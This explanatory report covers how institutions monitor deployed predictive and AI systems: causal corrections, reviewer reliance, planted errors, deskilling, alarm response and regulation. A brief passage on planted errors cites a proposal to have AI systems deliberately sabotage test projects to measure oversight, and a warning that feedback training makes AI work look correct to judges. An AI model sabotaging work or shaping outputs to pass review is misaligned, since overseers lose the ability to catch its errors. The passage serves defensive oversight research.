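The procedures that track predictive values use weighting. If doctors leave one in ten patients of a certain kind without follow-up, each of those patients stands in for ten. As reliance grows and the share falls to one in 100, each stands in for 100, and a single unusual patient can change the chart substantially. If doctors choose freely, the hospital must also spend some time after deployment learning how they decide before it can start monitoring. The overconfidence chart needs no weights or waiting period. It adds up the gaps between predicted risks and actual outcomes, counting only overconfident errors.

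The researchers simulated 12 kinds of decline. Patients' risks shifted by 10 or 20 percentage points, with or without follow-up, in everyone, in a subgroup the hospital was watching, or in one it hadn't thought to define. They report detection speeds as curves, and the ranking was fairly consistent:

- The overconfidence charts were the fastest of the six in every setting, and their lead tended to be larger when the decline was smaller or affected fewer patients.
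- Subgroup charts beat average charts in some settings and lost in others, depending on how widespread the decline was and whether it fell within a subgroup the hospital was watching.
- Randomising treatment sped up detection when risks changed for patients with follow-up, because doctors left to themselves chose follow-up less often. It slowed detection when risks changed for patients without it. For the overconfidence charts it made little difference.

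They also tested an uncorrected chart of observed predictive values. It was the fastest method when the whole population changed, but one of the slowest in some other settings. Its speed is misleading because positive predictive value dropped as soon as the simulated model went into use, before anything had gone wrong.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that an overconfidence chart based on ordinary records is a reasonable choice for this model. Their simulation favored that choice because the simulated doctors based their decisions only on the model's predictions. Real doctors also have reasons that aren't recorded, so the chart may raise an alarm because they have changed how they choose patients. It can also raise one because the model was slightly miscalibrated in some small group from the start. Ansari and colleagues' main criticism of this approach is that an alarm doesn't show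 how accurate the model now is.

### Why the papers disagree about negative predictive value

Ansari and colleagues prove that negative predictive value needs no correction if the model has an effect only through its alerts. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues say that the observed value is too high. Both are right because they measure different things.

Suppose doctors use their own judgement to treat 400 of the 8,000 patients without an alert. Those 400 include 80 of the 200 who would deteriorate without treatment, and treatment saves 40 of the 80.

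| Question | Patients counted | Deteriorations | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do patients without an alert do under usual care? | 8,000 | 160 | 98.0% |
| How would they do if nobody treated them? | 8,000 | 200 | 97.5% |
| How do the untreated ones do? | 7,600 | 120 | 98.4% |

Ansari and colleagues want the figure under usual care. Doctors would have treated the same 400 patients without the model, so the hospital can read that figure, 98.0%, from its log. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues define predictive values separately for each treatment, so they want the 97.5%. The hospital can get only the 98.4% for untreated patients from its log, which is too high because doctors treated many of the patients in danger and so removed them from this group. The gap is large relative to the rate of deterioration, which is 1.6% among untreated patients in the log but would be 2.5%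 among all patients without an alert if doctors treated none of them.

A hospital deciding whether to keep its model should use the figure for usual care, because its doctors will go on using their judgement either way. If it plans to cut the staff who catch those 80 patients, it needs the figure for no treatment.

### Choosing a design

Hospitals have the best options before they deploy a model. They can run it without showing staff its alerts, then introduce it ward by ward in random order, which measures both its accuracy and its benefit. This design is also the easiest to defend, because nobody yet knows whether the alerts help.

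If a model is already in use but no trial has shown that it helps, a temporary hold-out group is still reasonable. The hospital should set the group's size in advance, as in the table of hidden alerts. Someone outside the project should check the results regularly and end the test early if patients are being harmed. For slow or mild outcomes, such as admissions over the next year, a small permanent group may be acceptable, and it also provides data unaffected by alerts for updating the model.

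When good evidence shows that the alerts save lives, a causal correction is usually the better choice. The hospital should calculate the model's accuracy using the highest and lowest plausible effects of the treatment, and report the resulting range instead of a single figure. If the treatment's effect is so uncertain that the range runs from poor to excellent, the hospital doesn't know how accurate its model is and shouldn't present the observed figures as the model's true accuracy.

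Under any design, staff should record which alerts they acted on and why they skipped the others, because most of the corrections are less reliable without those reasons. They should also follow up patients without an alert, whose outcomes the model distorts least. If the hospital has both a hold-out group and a causal correction, it should also compare their results. In the example, suppose 100 hidden alerts gave a deterioration rate of 40%, while the correction gave 25%. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, so at least one of the correction's assumptions is probably false. The hospital should rely on the hold-out group until it finds out which.

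## Keeping people able to notice errors

The checks and corrections in the earlier sections depend on people recognising wrong outputs, which automation complacency makes less likely. An institution can gauge this effect by measuring which outputs its staff accept and reject.

### Measuring reliance on right and wrong outputs

Suppose two teams each review 1,000 outputs from the same system, 40 of which are wrong.

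| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Agreement with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 912 of 960 | 38 of 40 | 95% |
| Team B | 948 of 960 | 2 of 40 | 95% |

A manager who tracked only agreement would rate the teams as equal, even though Team B is much better at catching errors. Team B catches 38 of the 40 errors and wrongly rejects only 12 right outputs. Team A accepts 95% of outputs whether they are right or wrong, so it would do just as well by rejecting one output in 20 at random.

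The manager therefore needs to know both what share of right outputs a team accepts and what share of wrong ones it catches. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, like picking out a faint sound from noise. In such a task, a high catch rate does not show skill by itself, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error. The manager should also split both rates by type of case. If 30 of the 40 errors are misspelled names and ten are wrong drug doses, a team that catches every misspelling and no wrong doses still has a catch rate of 75%.

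Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that lawyers need these two rates for each AI tool and each legal task. New York's model court rule tells lawyers to "carefully review" filings they prepared with AI. Williams finds that the state's courts and bar associations also keep asking for error rates that nobody has produced.

If staff write down their own answer before seeing the system's, the institution can also separate cases where the system changed their minds from cases where they already agreed with it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures that researchers use:

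relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the person started wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person started right and the AI was wrong

Suppose a nurse starts out wrong in 50 cases where the model is right, and switches to the model's answer in 40 of them. In 20 other cases the nurse starts out right and the model is wrong, and the nurse keeps the right answer in only five. Relative AI reliance is 80% (40 of 50), and relative self-reliance is 25% (5 of 20). The nurse is mostly just following the model, switching almost as often when it is wrong (75%) as when it is right (80%), so the 80% is less good than it sounds. Neither measure counts cases where the nurse and the model both start out wrong, which may be the most dangerous because often nothing prompts a second look.

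Ratings of trust are a poor substitute for these measures. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI's assessments of skin lesions. People's trust in each prediction correlated at 0.87 with their estimate of its accuracy, so the two questions measured nearly the same thing. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) points out that people can also change their stated opinion of a system and still rely on it as before.

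People's confidence in their own checking is also a poor guide to whether they have caught an error. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the defects. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed them, and some saw evidence of them but misread it.

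### Asking people to decide first

"Cognitive forcing" steps interrupt people's habit of accepting a system's output, for example by having them commit to an answer before they see the system's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such steps in an experiment where 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI named the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

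| | Right on all questions | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| With a forcing step | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people working without AI still did much better on those questions. The effects of the three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

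*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that forcing steps reduce reliance on right outputs as well as wrong ones. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people answered correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once, and about 67% with a forcing step. If the same rates held for a system that was wrong only 5% of the time, forcing steps would add about one right answer per 100 questions and lose nearly five. Forcing steps could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong output does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

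The steps don't help everyone equally. The share of people who found the best possible replacement when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy demanding thinking and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the smaller rise could have been chance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking.

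The kind of question reviewers are asked matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Questions about the assumptions behind a plan reduced over-reliance the most, without making the work more mentally demanding. Users thought questions about what would happen if a step in the plan changed were more helpful, but those worked less well. Asking both kinds may have been no help or even harmful. A manager who chooses extra review steps by how thorough they sound, or by what staff prefer, could easily choose the wrong ones.

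Most of this evidence comes from people with no special knowledge of the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used novices. An exception among newer studies is *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), which studied 23 experienced quiz players. Each team agreed on an answer before seeing suggestions from two AI agents, then gave a final answer. Teams rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong AI one (1.7%) or failed to adopt a right AI answer (3.9%). But if one of the agents agreed with a team's wrong answer, the failure rate rose to 64.5%, so a second AI opinion can entrench a mistake. Every team answered before seeing the suggestions, so the study can't show how much answering first helped. The players also had good reason to be wary, because the agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%.

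### Confidence scores, warnings and explanations

Telling people when to doubt a system takes less of their time, but the evidence that it works is weak. In the meal experiment, showing a note about the AI's confidence when it was unsure made no significant difference. Gor and colleagues found that confidence scores were least useful to quiz teams when a team and an AI disagreed, which is when the teams most needed them. In those cases, using the AI's confidence to choose between the two answers worked about as well as chance.

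Ventura and colleagues warned one group of participants before they started that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could change the AI's verdict. The warning had a small and inconsistent effect on how well people's trust matched the AI's performance, and the match didn't improve over 15 cases. The set of cases that people happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in how far their trust was from the AI's performance, while the introduction they were given explained about 3%. Participants only rated predictions, so the study doesn't show whether a warning would change what people do.

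Explanations can make over-reliance worse, because a plausible reason makes a wrong output more convincing. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations increased acceptance of incorrect recommendations. It also cites five studies, totaling 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For example, if a sepsis alert gives a lactate result and its time as the reason, a nurse can look up the result in seconds. A colored patch on a chest scan doesn't save a doctor this effort, because the doctor still has to interpret the scan to know whether the patch matters.

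The quiz teams' results fit this pattern, since explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the field should stop trying to build trust through after-the-fact explanations and have experts verify outputs instead. That seems right for explanations nobody can check, but too sweeping for ones people can check quickly.

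### Planted errors and blinded second readings

An institution can use any of these remedies and still not know how many errors its reviewers miss. It can find out directly by planting errors. In airport security, software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, and managers can see how many each screener finds. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a similar procedure for scientific work. Someone independently establishes the right answer, introduces one known error, and compares what happens under neutral instructions and under explicit instructions to audit. The neutral instructions are closer to ordinary working conditions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI developers instruct a system to sabotage test projects, then report the share of attempts their oversight catches for each type of task.

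If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate is 75%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. If they also found 60 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 80 in total, of which about 20 got through.

This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI errors may not resemble human ones, and that training on human feedback makes an AI's work look correct to the people judging it. A mistake that a manager invents may therefore be too easy to spot, so real errors that once got past a reviewer make better test cases. A hospital should plant them in archived charts, since a fake alert on a live ward could lead to real treatment. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests, although even obvious planted errors can go unnoticed. In Anthropic's coding study, testers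 refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

Planted errors test only for mistakes somebody anticipated. In a blinded second reading, another person repeats the task on a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. A second reading can also reveal omissions. Williams points out that nothing in a legal document shows that its author missed a controlling case, so the only way to find out is to redo the research.

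The evidence for blinding is indirect. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who could see in their worklist whether the AI had tagged an examination as normal. Some read all the "normal" examinations in the AI-supported viewer, then switched to other software for the rest. The rest were therefore counted in the study's control group, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan. The radiologists had practical reasons for switching, but if a tag can change which software people use, it could also change how carefully they read the images.

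Second readers make mistakes too. Suppose a system is wrong in 1% of 1,000 cases and the second reader is wrong in 5%, independently. They will disagree about 59 times, and the system will be wrong in only about ten of those cases. A third reader then has to settle the disagreements, which adds to the cost, and nobody will review the cases where both made the same mistake.

### Whether people lose the skill

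Second readings are useful only if staff can still do the task unaided. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centers. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centers began using it routinely. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

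Nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in endoscopists* reports that doctors in the same study found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures when working *with* AI, which is also below the earlier rate without it. This makes a difference in patients more plausible, because lost skill could explain the lower rate only if it outweighed the software's help. The Hospitalist reports that detection without AI fell at all four centers, though by very different amounts, and that the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

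A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Mori was also the senior author of the Polish study. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

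| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their trial was also too small to rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and this group was gaining experience throughout the trial, which could hide a loss.

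In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, detection without AI also did not decline. But a letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. If so, a department's adenoma detection rate could hold steady while its doctors missed more of the most serious lesions.

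It is unclear whether regular work without the system preserves skill, but such work lets a department measure skill. The department needs about 800 colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, so it can track its doctors as a group but not individually. Patients treated without the AI also lose out if it helps, as it did with the less experienced Norwegian doctors. For tasks such as reading scans, staff can practise on archived cases instead. The department should score this practice against confirmed diagnoses, not the AI's answers, because people may repeat the system's mistakes when working alone, which *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* calls inherited bias.

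### The dispute over trust calibration

Most of these remedies aim to match people's reliance to the system's reliability, but some critics think this is often the wrong goal. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that such trust calibration suits well-defined problems but that researchers apply it far more widely. In the paper's example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches, and an AI recommends the left path because it is shorter. The AI is right about the distance, but the hiker finds no trees for shelter on that path, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to believe the AI about the distance, but the important decision was whether to take the shortest path at all rather than wait or turn back.

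Calibrating trust requires a known right answer, but Benk and Sokol say many real decisions don't have one. It also assumes a fixed set of goals and options, but an AI can change what its users want while they are deciding. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a tool that compared an estimate of an AI's trustworthiness with an estimate of the user's trust. Every session started in "under-trust" before the user and the AI had exchanged a word, so the gap came from measuring the two differently.

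Defenders of the goal think it needs better measurement. *The Belief Update Gate* calls it the right broad question, provided researchers separate changes in what people believe about a system from changes in how they use it. Williams focuses on reliance rather than trust, because the law regulates conduct, not attitudes, and lawyers have to accept or reject each output whatever their attitude. Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows the value of every outcome. Benk and Sokol discuss this comparison and argue that it works only once someone has settled what the decision is.

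Benk and Sokol accept trust calibration for well-defined problems, so the two sides are closer than this suggests. The hospital's warning model is used for such a problem, because a patient either deteriorates or doesn't. It therefore makes sense to ask how many of the model's misses the nurses catch. The example of the survival model supports the critics' view. The model's prediction that half of group A would survive with treatment was correct, and doctors were right to believe it, but withholding treatment on that basis caused 300 extra deaths. Better-calibrated trust would not have prevented those deaths, because someone needed to ask whether predicted survival was a good basis for rationing.

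### How many outputs to check

Where right answers do exist, an institution has to decide how many outputs to check independently. The rule of three applies here too: if 1% of outputs are wrong, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one error. Reviewers who recognise only half of the errors they look at need about twice as many checks. The table shows how many it takes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error:

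| Share of outputs that are wrong | If reviewers recognise every error | If they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 239 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

In the hospital example, 2.5% of patients without an alert would deteriorate, so nurses would need to recheck 119 of them. At ten minutes each, that would take about 20 hours. Planted errors can show which column of the table applies.

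These numbers are enough to show that errors exist but not to measure how common they are. If 300 checks turn up three errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

The faster staff check outputs, the less harm a new fault can do before they find it. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs a day, staff check ten of them, and an update makes 1% of outputs wrong. Staff will take 30 days to reach 300 checks, and the system will have made about 300 errors by then. An institution that can tolerate only 50 errors needs to check about 60 outputs a day.

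A small group of cases needs its own sample. If a group makes up 2% of cases and a fifth of its outputs are wrong, 300 checks across all cases have a 30% chance of missing all of those errors. Checking 14 cases within the group would give a 95% chance of finding one.

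## Responding to an alarm and assigning responsibility

When checks turn up more errors than usual, somebody has to decide what to do about the system. An alarm is evidence that something has changed, but seldom of what. Staff should rule out the simplest explanations first and leave changes to the model until last:

1. Check for data faults, such as a laboratory feed that has stopped or a department that has begun to record outcomes differently.
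2. Find out whether the change is in the cases, in how people use the system, or in the system itself.
3. Limit use of the system in the affected group and leave it on elsewhere.
4. If that isn't enough, fall back to an earlier method, such as the previous version or a paper checklist.
5. Only then recalibrate the model (correct its stated probabilities), retrain it on newer data, or retire it.

If a wrong output could kill someone within hours, staff should limit or stop the system at once and investigate afterwards. They should still copy the log first, because every measure they take will change the data.

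### One alarm with two possible causes

Suppose the hospital counts deteriorations among patients without an alert. In 2,000 admissions there are 1,600 such patients, and about 40 of them usually deteriorate (2.5%). In the latest 2,000 admissions, 60 do. If the usual rate still held, a count that high would occur only once or twice in a thousand such periods.

The hospital's data team first checks the readings for a jump in the number of zeros. A jump could mean that the laboratory's software had begun to send missing results as zeros, which would have made the model score sick patients as healthy. The team also reads the 60 charts to check that nobody has started counting planned transfers to intensive care as deteriorations. Then it runs last year's patient data through the current software. If the scores are the same as before, no update has changed the model.

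Two explanations remain. Nurses used to take an extra look at 1,000 of the 1,600 patients, and they may have cut back because the model had done so well. Or a new infection may have raised every patient's risk by half without changing the readings. Both produce 60 deteriorations, but they differ in other ways:

| | Usual | Nurses cut back | New infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients without an alert who got an extra look | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
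| Deteriorations among them | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Patients without an alert who got none | 600 | 1,100 | 600 |
| Deteriorations among them | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| Deteriorations among the 400 patients with an alert | 80 | 80 | 120 |

The first and last rows are the most useful. Nurses record each set of vital signs they take, so the hospital can count the extra looks exactly. Among patients with an alert, a rise from 80 deteriorations to 120 is far too large to be chance. The second row is weak evidence, since 15 deteriorations instead of 10 could easily be bad luck. It can also mislead, because if nurses stopped looking at the patients who seemed safest, the rest would be sicker on average, and more of them would deteriorate even without an infection.

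The hospital can protect patients before it knows which explanation is right. Under either one, the danger is in treating the absence of an alert as a sign of safety, so staff can leave the alerts on and give every patient without an alert an extra look. If the infection is the cause and the looks work as well as the table implies, this takes another 100 hours of nurses' time and prevents about 36 of the 45 deteriorations among patients who would have had no look. If the excess is limited to two wards, the hospital can add the extra looks only in those wards.

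Switching the model off would probably be a mistake. During the infection, 300 patients in every 2,000 admissions are in danger, and the model still alerts staff to 240 of them. Treatment saves half of those, or 120. If the hospital fell back on a paper checklist that caught 180 of the 300, or 60%, treatment would save only 90. A weakened system can still be better than its fallback, so the hospital should compare the two on current patients before switching.

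The right response depends on what caused the alarm. If nurses cut back on the extra looks, the model needs no repair, and the hospital should restore the looks and find out why nurses cut back. If there is an infection, the model still ranks patients as well as before, but its stated risks are a third too low. Recalibrating the model would correct the risks and put more patients above the alert threshold, but the hospital would have to undo the correction when the infection passed. Retraining makes sense if the infection endangers some kinds of patient much more than others, because then the ranking is wrong too. If no version of the model does better than the checklist on current patients, the hospital should retire the model.

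### Why retraining first destroys the evidence

If the hospital had retrained the model as soon as the alarm went off, the new version would have learned a risk of 3.75% for patients without an alert, whichever explanation was true. The chart would then have compared new results with 3.75% instead of 2.5%, and the alarm would have stopped. If the nurses had cut back, they could have continued to do so, and the hospital would have accepted 20 extra deteriorations in every 2,000 admissions as normal. The new version would also have issued alerts for different patients, making later results hard to compare with earlier ones.

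The survival model is a worse case, because refitting it removed a 30-point gap between prediction and outcome and made it perfectly calibrated, but the deaths continued.

Other responses can also hide evidence. Rao and colleagues describe a workshop where someone asked how linking monitoring more closely to intervention affects the monitoring of drift. In the hospital example, giving patients without an alert an extra look would reduce the deteriorations among them to about 24 if there is an infection and about 16 if there isn't. Both are well below the usual 40, so the chart would show an improvement even while an infection spread. Staff should therefore record the date of each measure and keep watching the patients with an alert, because their care hasn't changed.

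A hospital that retrains its model can preserve most of the evidence by continuing to run the old version silently and saving its past predictions, the thresholds used and a record of who got treatment.

### What to settle before the first alarm

**Thresholds.** The hospital in the example might decide to investigate when 55 of every 1,600 patients without an alert deteriorate, and to stop treating the absence of an alert as reassuring when 60 do. It should write these numbers down before it starts using the model, since people who depend on a system will find reasons to wait for more data. It also needs to know the usual rate to judge whether 60 is high. Practitioners at the workshops told Rao and colleagues that they needed both baselines and "deviation thresholds" to trigger a review or correction.

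An older method can serve as a fallback only if its software still runs and enough staff remember how to work without the new one. A hospital that has cut its staff to the number needed when the model's alerts are available has no working fallback, even if its policy lists one. A hospital can test its fallback with a drill in which one ward works without the model for a shift while someone outside the ward watches the model's scores for emergencies.

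Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports a talk by Marcus Schabacker, head of the healthcare safety nonprofit ECRI, who urged hospitals to settle, before introducing a tool, who has the authority to intervene. The article distinguishes between overriding a single output, suspending the system across a unit, and deciding that it is safe to turn back on. It also recommends drills to test whether the arrangements work.

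These decisions probably belong to different people. The nurse in charge of a shift should be able to suspend the model, because a committee might not meet for a week. The decision to restart it should go to someone who neither built it nor argued for buying it. Suspension can also harm patients, since the model's alerts normally prevent one deterioration for every 25 admissions, so whoever suspends the model must also be able to call in staff for the fallback. Many institutions haven't settled any of this. Rao and colleagues quote one workshop participant asking, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

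After an update, counting all of the old record can hide a bad update, but discarding all of it wastes evidence. One workable rule is to run the new version on old cases and carry over the record only where the output is the same. Suppose the old version handled 30,000 cases without an error, and the new one gives the same output on 98% of them. The record is then little evidence about the other 2%. To show that errors on those cases add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the overall error rate, staff need to show that the new version is wrong on at most 1 in 200 of them. By the rule of three, that takes 600 checks without an error. A random sample would need about 30,000 outputs to include 600 such cases, so staff should select them deliberately.

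Old outcomes can sometimes replace new checks, but not when the old model's output affected those outcomes. If the new hospital model adds an alert for a patient, the old record shows whether that patient deteriorated without one. If it drops an alert, the old record shows only how the patient did after staff responded to that alert. The hospital therefore needs entirely new evidence about dropped alerts, which are the more dangerous kind of change.

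### What regulators required in late 2026

US banks have the most detailed guidance, but regulators recently softened it. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with a letter known as SR 26-2. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), sound practice still includes "outcomes analysis", which means comparing a model's outputs with what happened, and ongoing monitoring for changes in customers, products and markets. If results stay outside the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. It can also use an overlay, a correction that staff add to the model's output.

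The guidance also calls for checking, or "effective challenge," by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed. A bank should also monitor models it buys, even if the seller won't reveal how they work.

The guidance is not enforceable. Examiners won't criticise a bank for ignoring it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They left out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring formula but not an AI agent that reads applications and recommends decisions. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two agencies, promised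 a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

US policy on monitoring AI medical devices is less settled. In September 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for public comment on how to measure these devices' performance in real use, and how to detect, assess and mitigate changes in it over time (FDA, 2025). Comments closed on 1 December. The agency did not intend the request to set new expectations, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *FDA seeks input on real world performance of AI enabled medical devices* (2025).

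Over the following year, the FDA consulted further and started work on collecting data. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that covers monitoring after sale, among other topics. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life was still not final in October. On 3 December, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. According to Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish dashboards, but it will be recruiting those hospitals until March 2027. None of these steps by itself requires anyone to measure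 a device's accuracy after it goes on sale.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its text deals directly with several of the problems here. As adopted in 2024, it sets these duties for "high-risk" systems:

- Article 14 requires developers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output, and stop the system.
- Article 15 covers systems that go on learning in use. Developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops.
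- Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. They must suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.
- Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 delays key obligations (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots. The later date would apply to a hospital warning model if EU law treats it as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

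The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. A developer who follows an official standard is presumed to comply, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Developers therefore know they will have to deal with feedback loops but have no official standard for doing so.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) helps explain why the standards are hard to write. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. They found no trusted guidelines for monitoring methods and little agreement on what to measure. True outcomes were often late, expensive or unavailable, and participants were unsure what the plan was once someone found an anomaly. The report sets no requirements and is mainly about generative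 AI, which the bank guidance leaves out.

### Whether these rules would catch the survival model

The survival model looks more accurate because the hospital withholds treatment from patients the model scores poorly. None of these rules would reliably expose this problem, although some would give a careful reviewer a chance to notice it.

Following the bank guidance would probably reveal such a problem and then help to hide it. In the case of the bank whose higher interest rates push borrowers into default, outcomes analysis would show that more of them default than the model predicted. The bank could then recalibrate the model, which is one of the remedies the guidance lists. After a few recalibrations, the model's predictions would match the defaults they were helping to cause, and the model would pass every later check. An independent expert could ask whether the interest rate was causing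 the defaults, but the guidance does not call for this.

For medical devices, ECRI's dashboards will reveal the survival model's harm to patients if they compare predicted with actual survival in each group, at least until someone refits the model. If ECRI decides to measure AUC instead, the model will appear to improve from 0.66 to 0.80 as more patients die.

The EU's rule on feedback loops comes closest to addressing this problem, but it covers only systems that continue to learn after release. A survival model that nobody retrains can cause the same 300 deaths. It is unclear whether a model counts as continuing to learn if the developer refits it every few years and releases each version separately. The rule on automation bias doesn't help much, because the doctors were right to believe the prediction. Developers would have to collect performance data, but the data will be reassuring if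 they define performance as accuracy. A hospital has a duty to suspend the system only when it has a reason for concern, which a good accuracy record doesn't provide.

The NIST report identifies feedback loops between people and AI as a neglected subject. But its examples are mostly about using customers' feedback to improve a model and results from live systems to improve tests, not predictions that cause their own outcomes.

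A rule aimed at this problem would require institutions to report what happened to people whose treatment changed because of a prediction, and to compare them with similar people from before the system was in use. For the survival model, the hospital would report that 200 people in group A survived, compared with 500 before. This wouldn't prove that the model was to blame, since the treatment had become scarce and some patients had to go without it. But the hospital would have to explain why those patients, rather than others, lost it.

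### Flexible or binding rules

One argument for flexible rules is that institutions differ. The bank regulators argue that a practice that works well at one bank may be ineffective at another, and Rao and colleagues found that monitoring depends heavily on what a system is for. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber still supports regulation that judges devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and is too demanding of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments only postponed the problem.

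A better argument for flexibility is that regulators might require the wrong measurement. If a law required hospitals to keep AUC above 0.75, the survival model would fall short before it began to cause deaths and comply afterward. A warning model could also fall short if its alerts saved people and so lowered its AUC.

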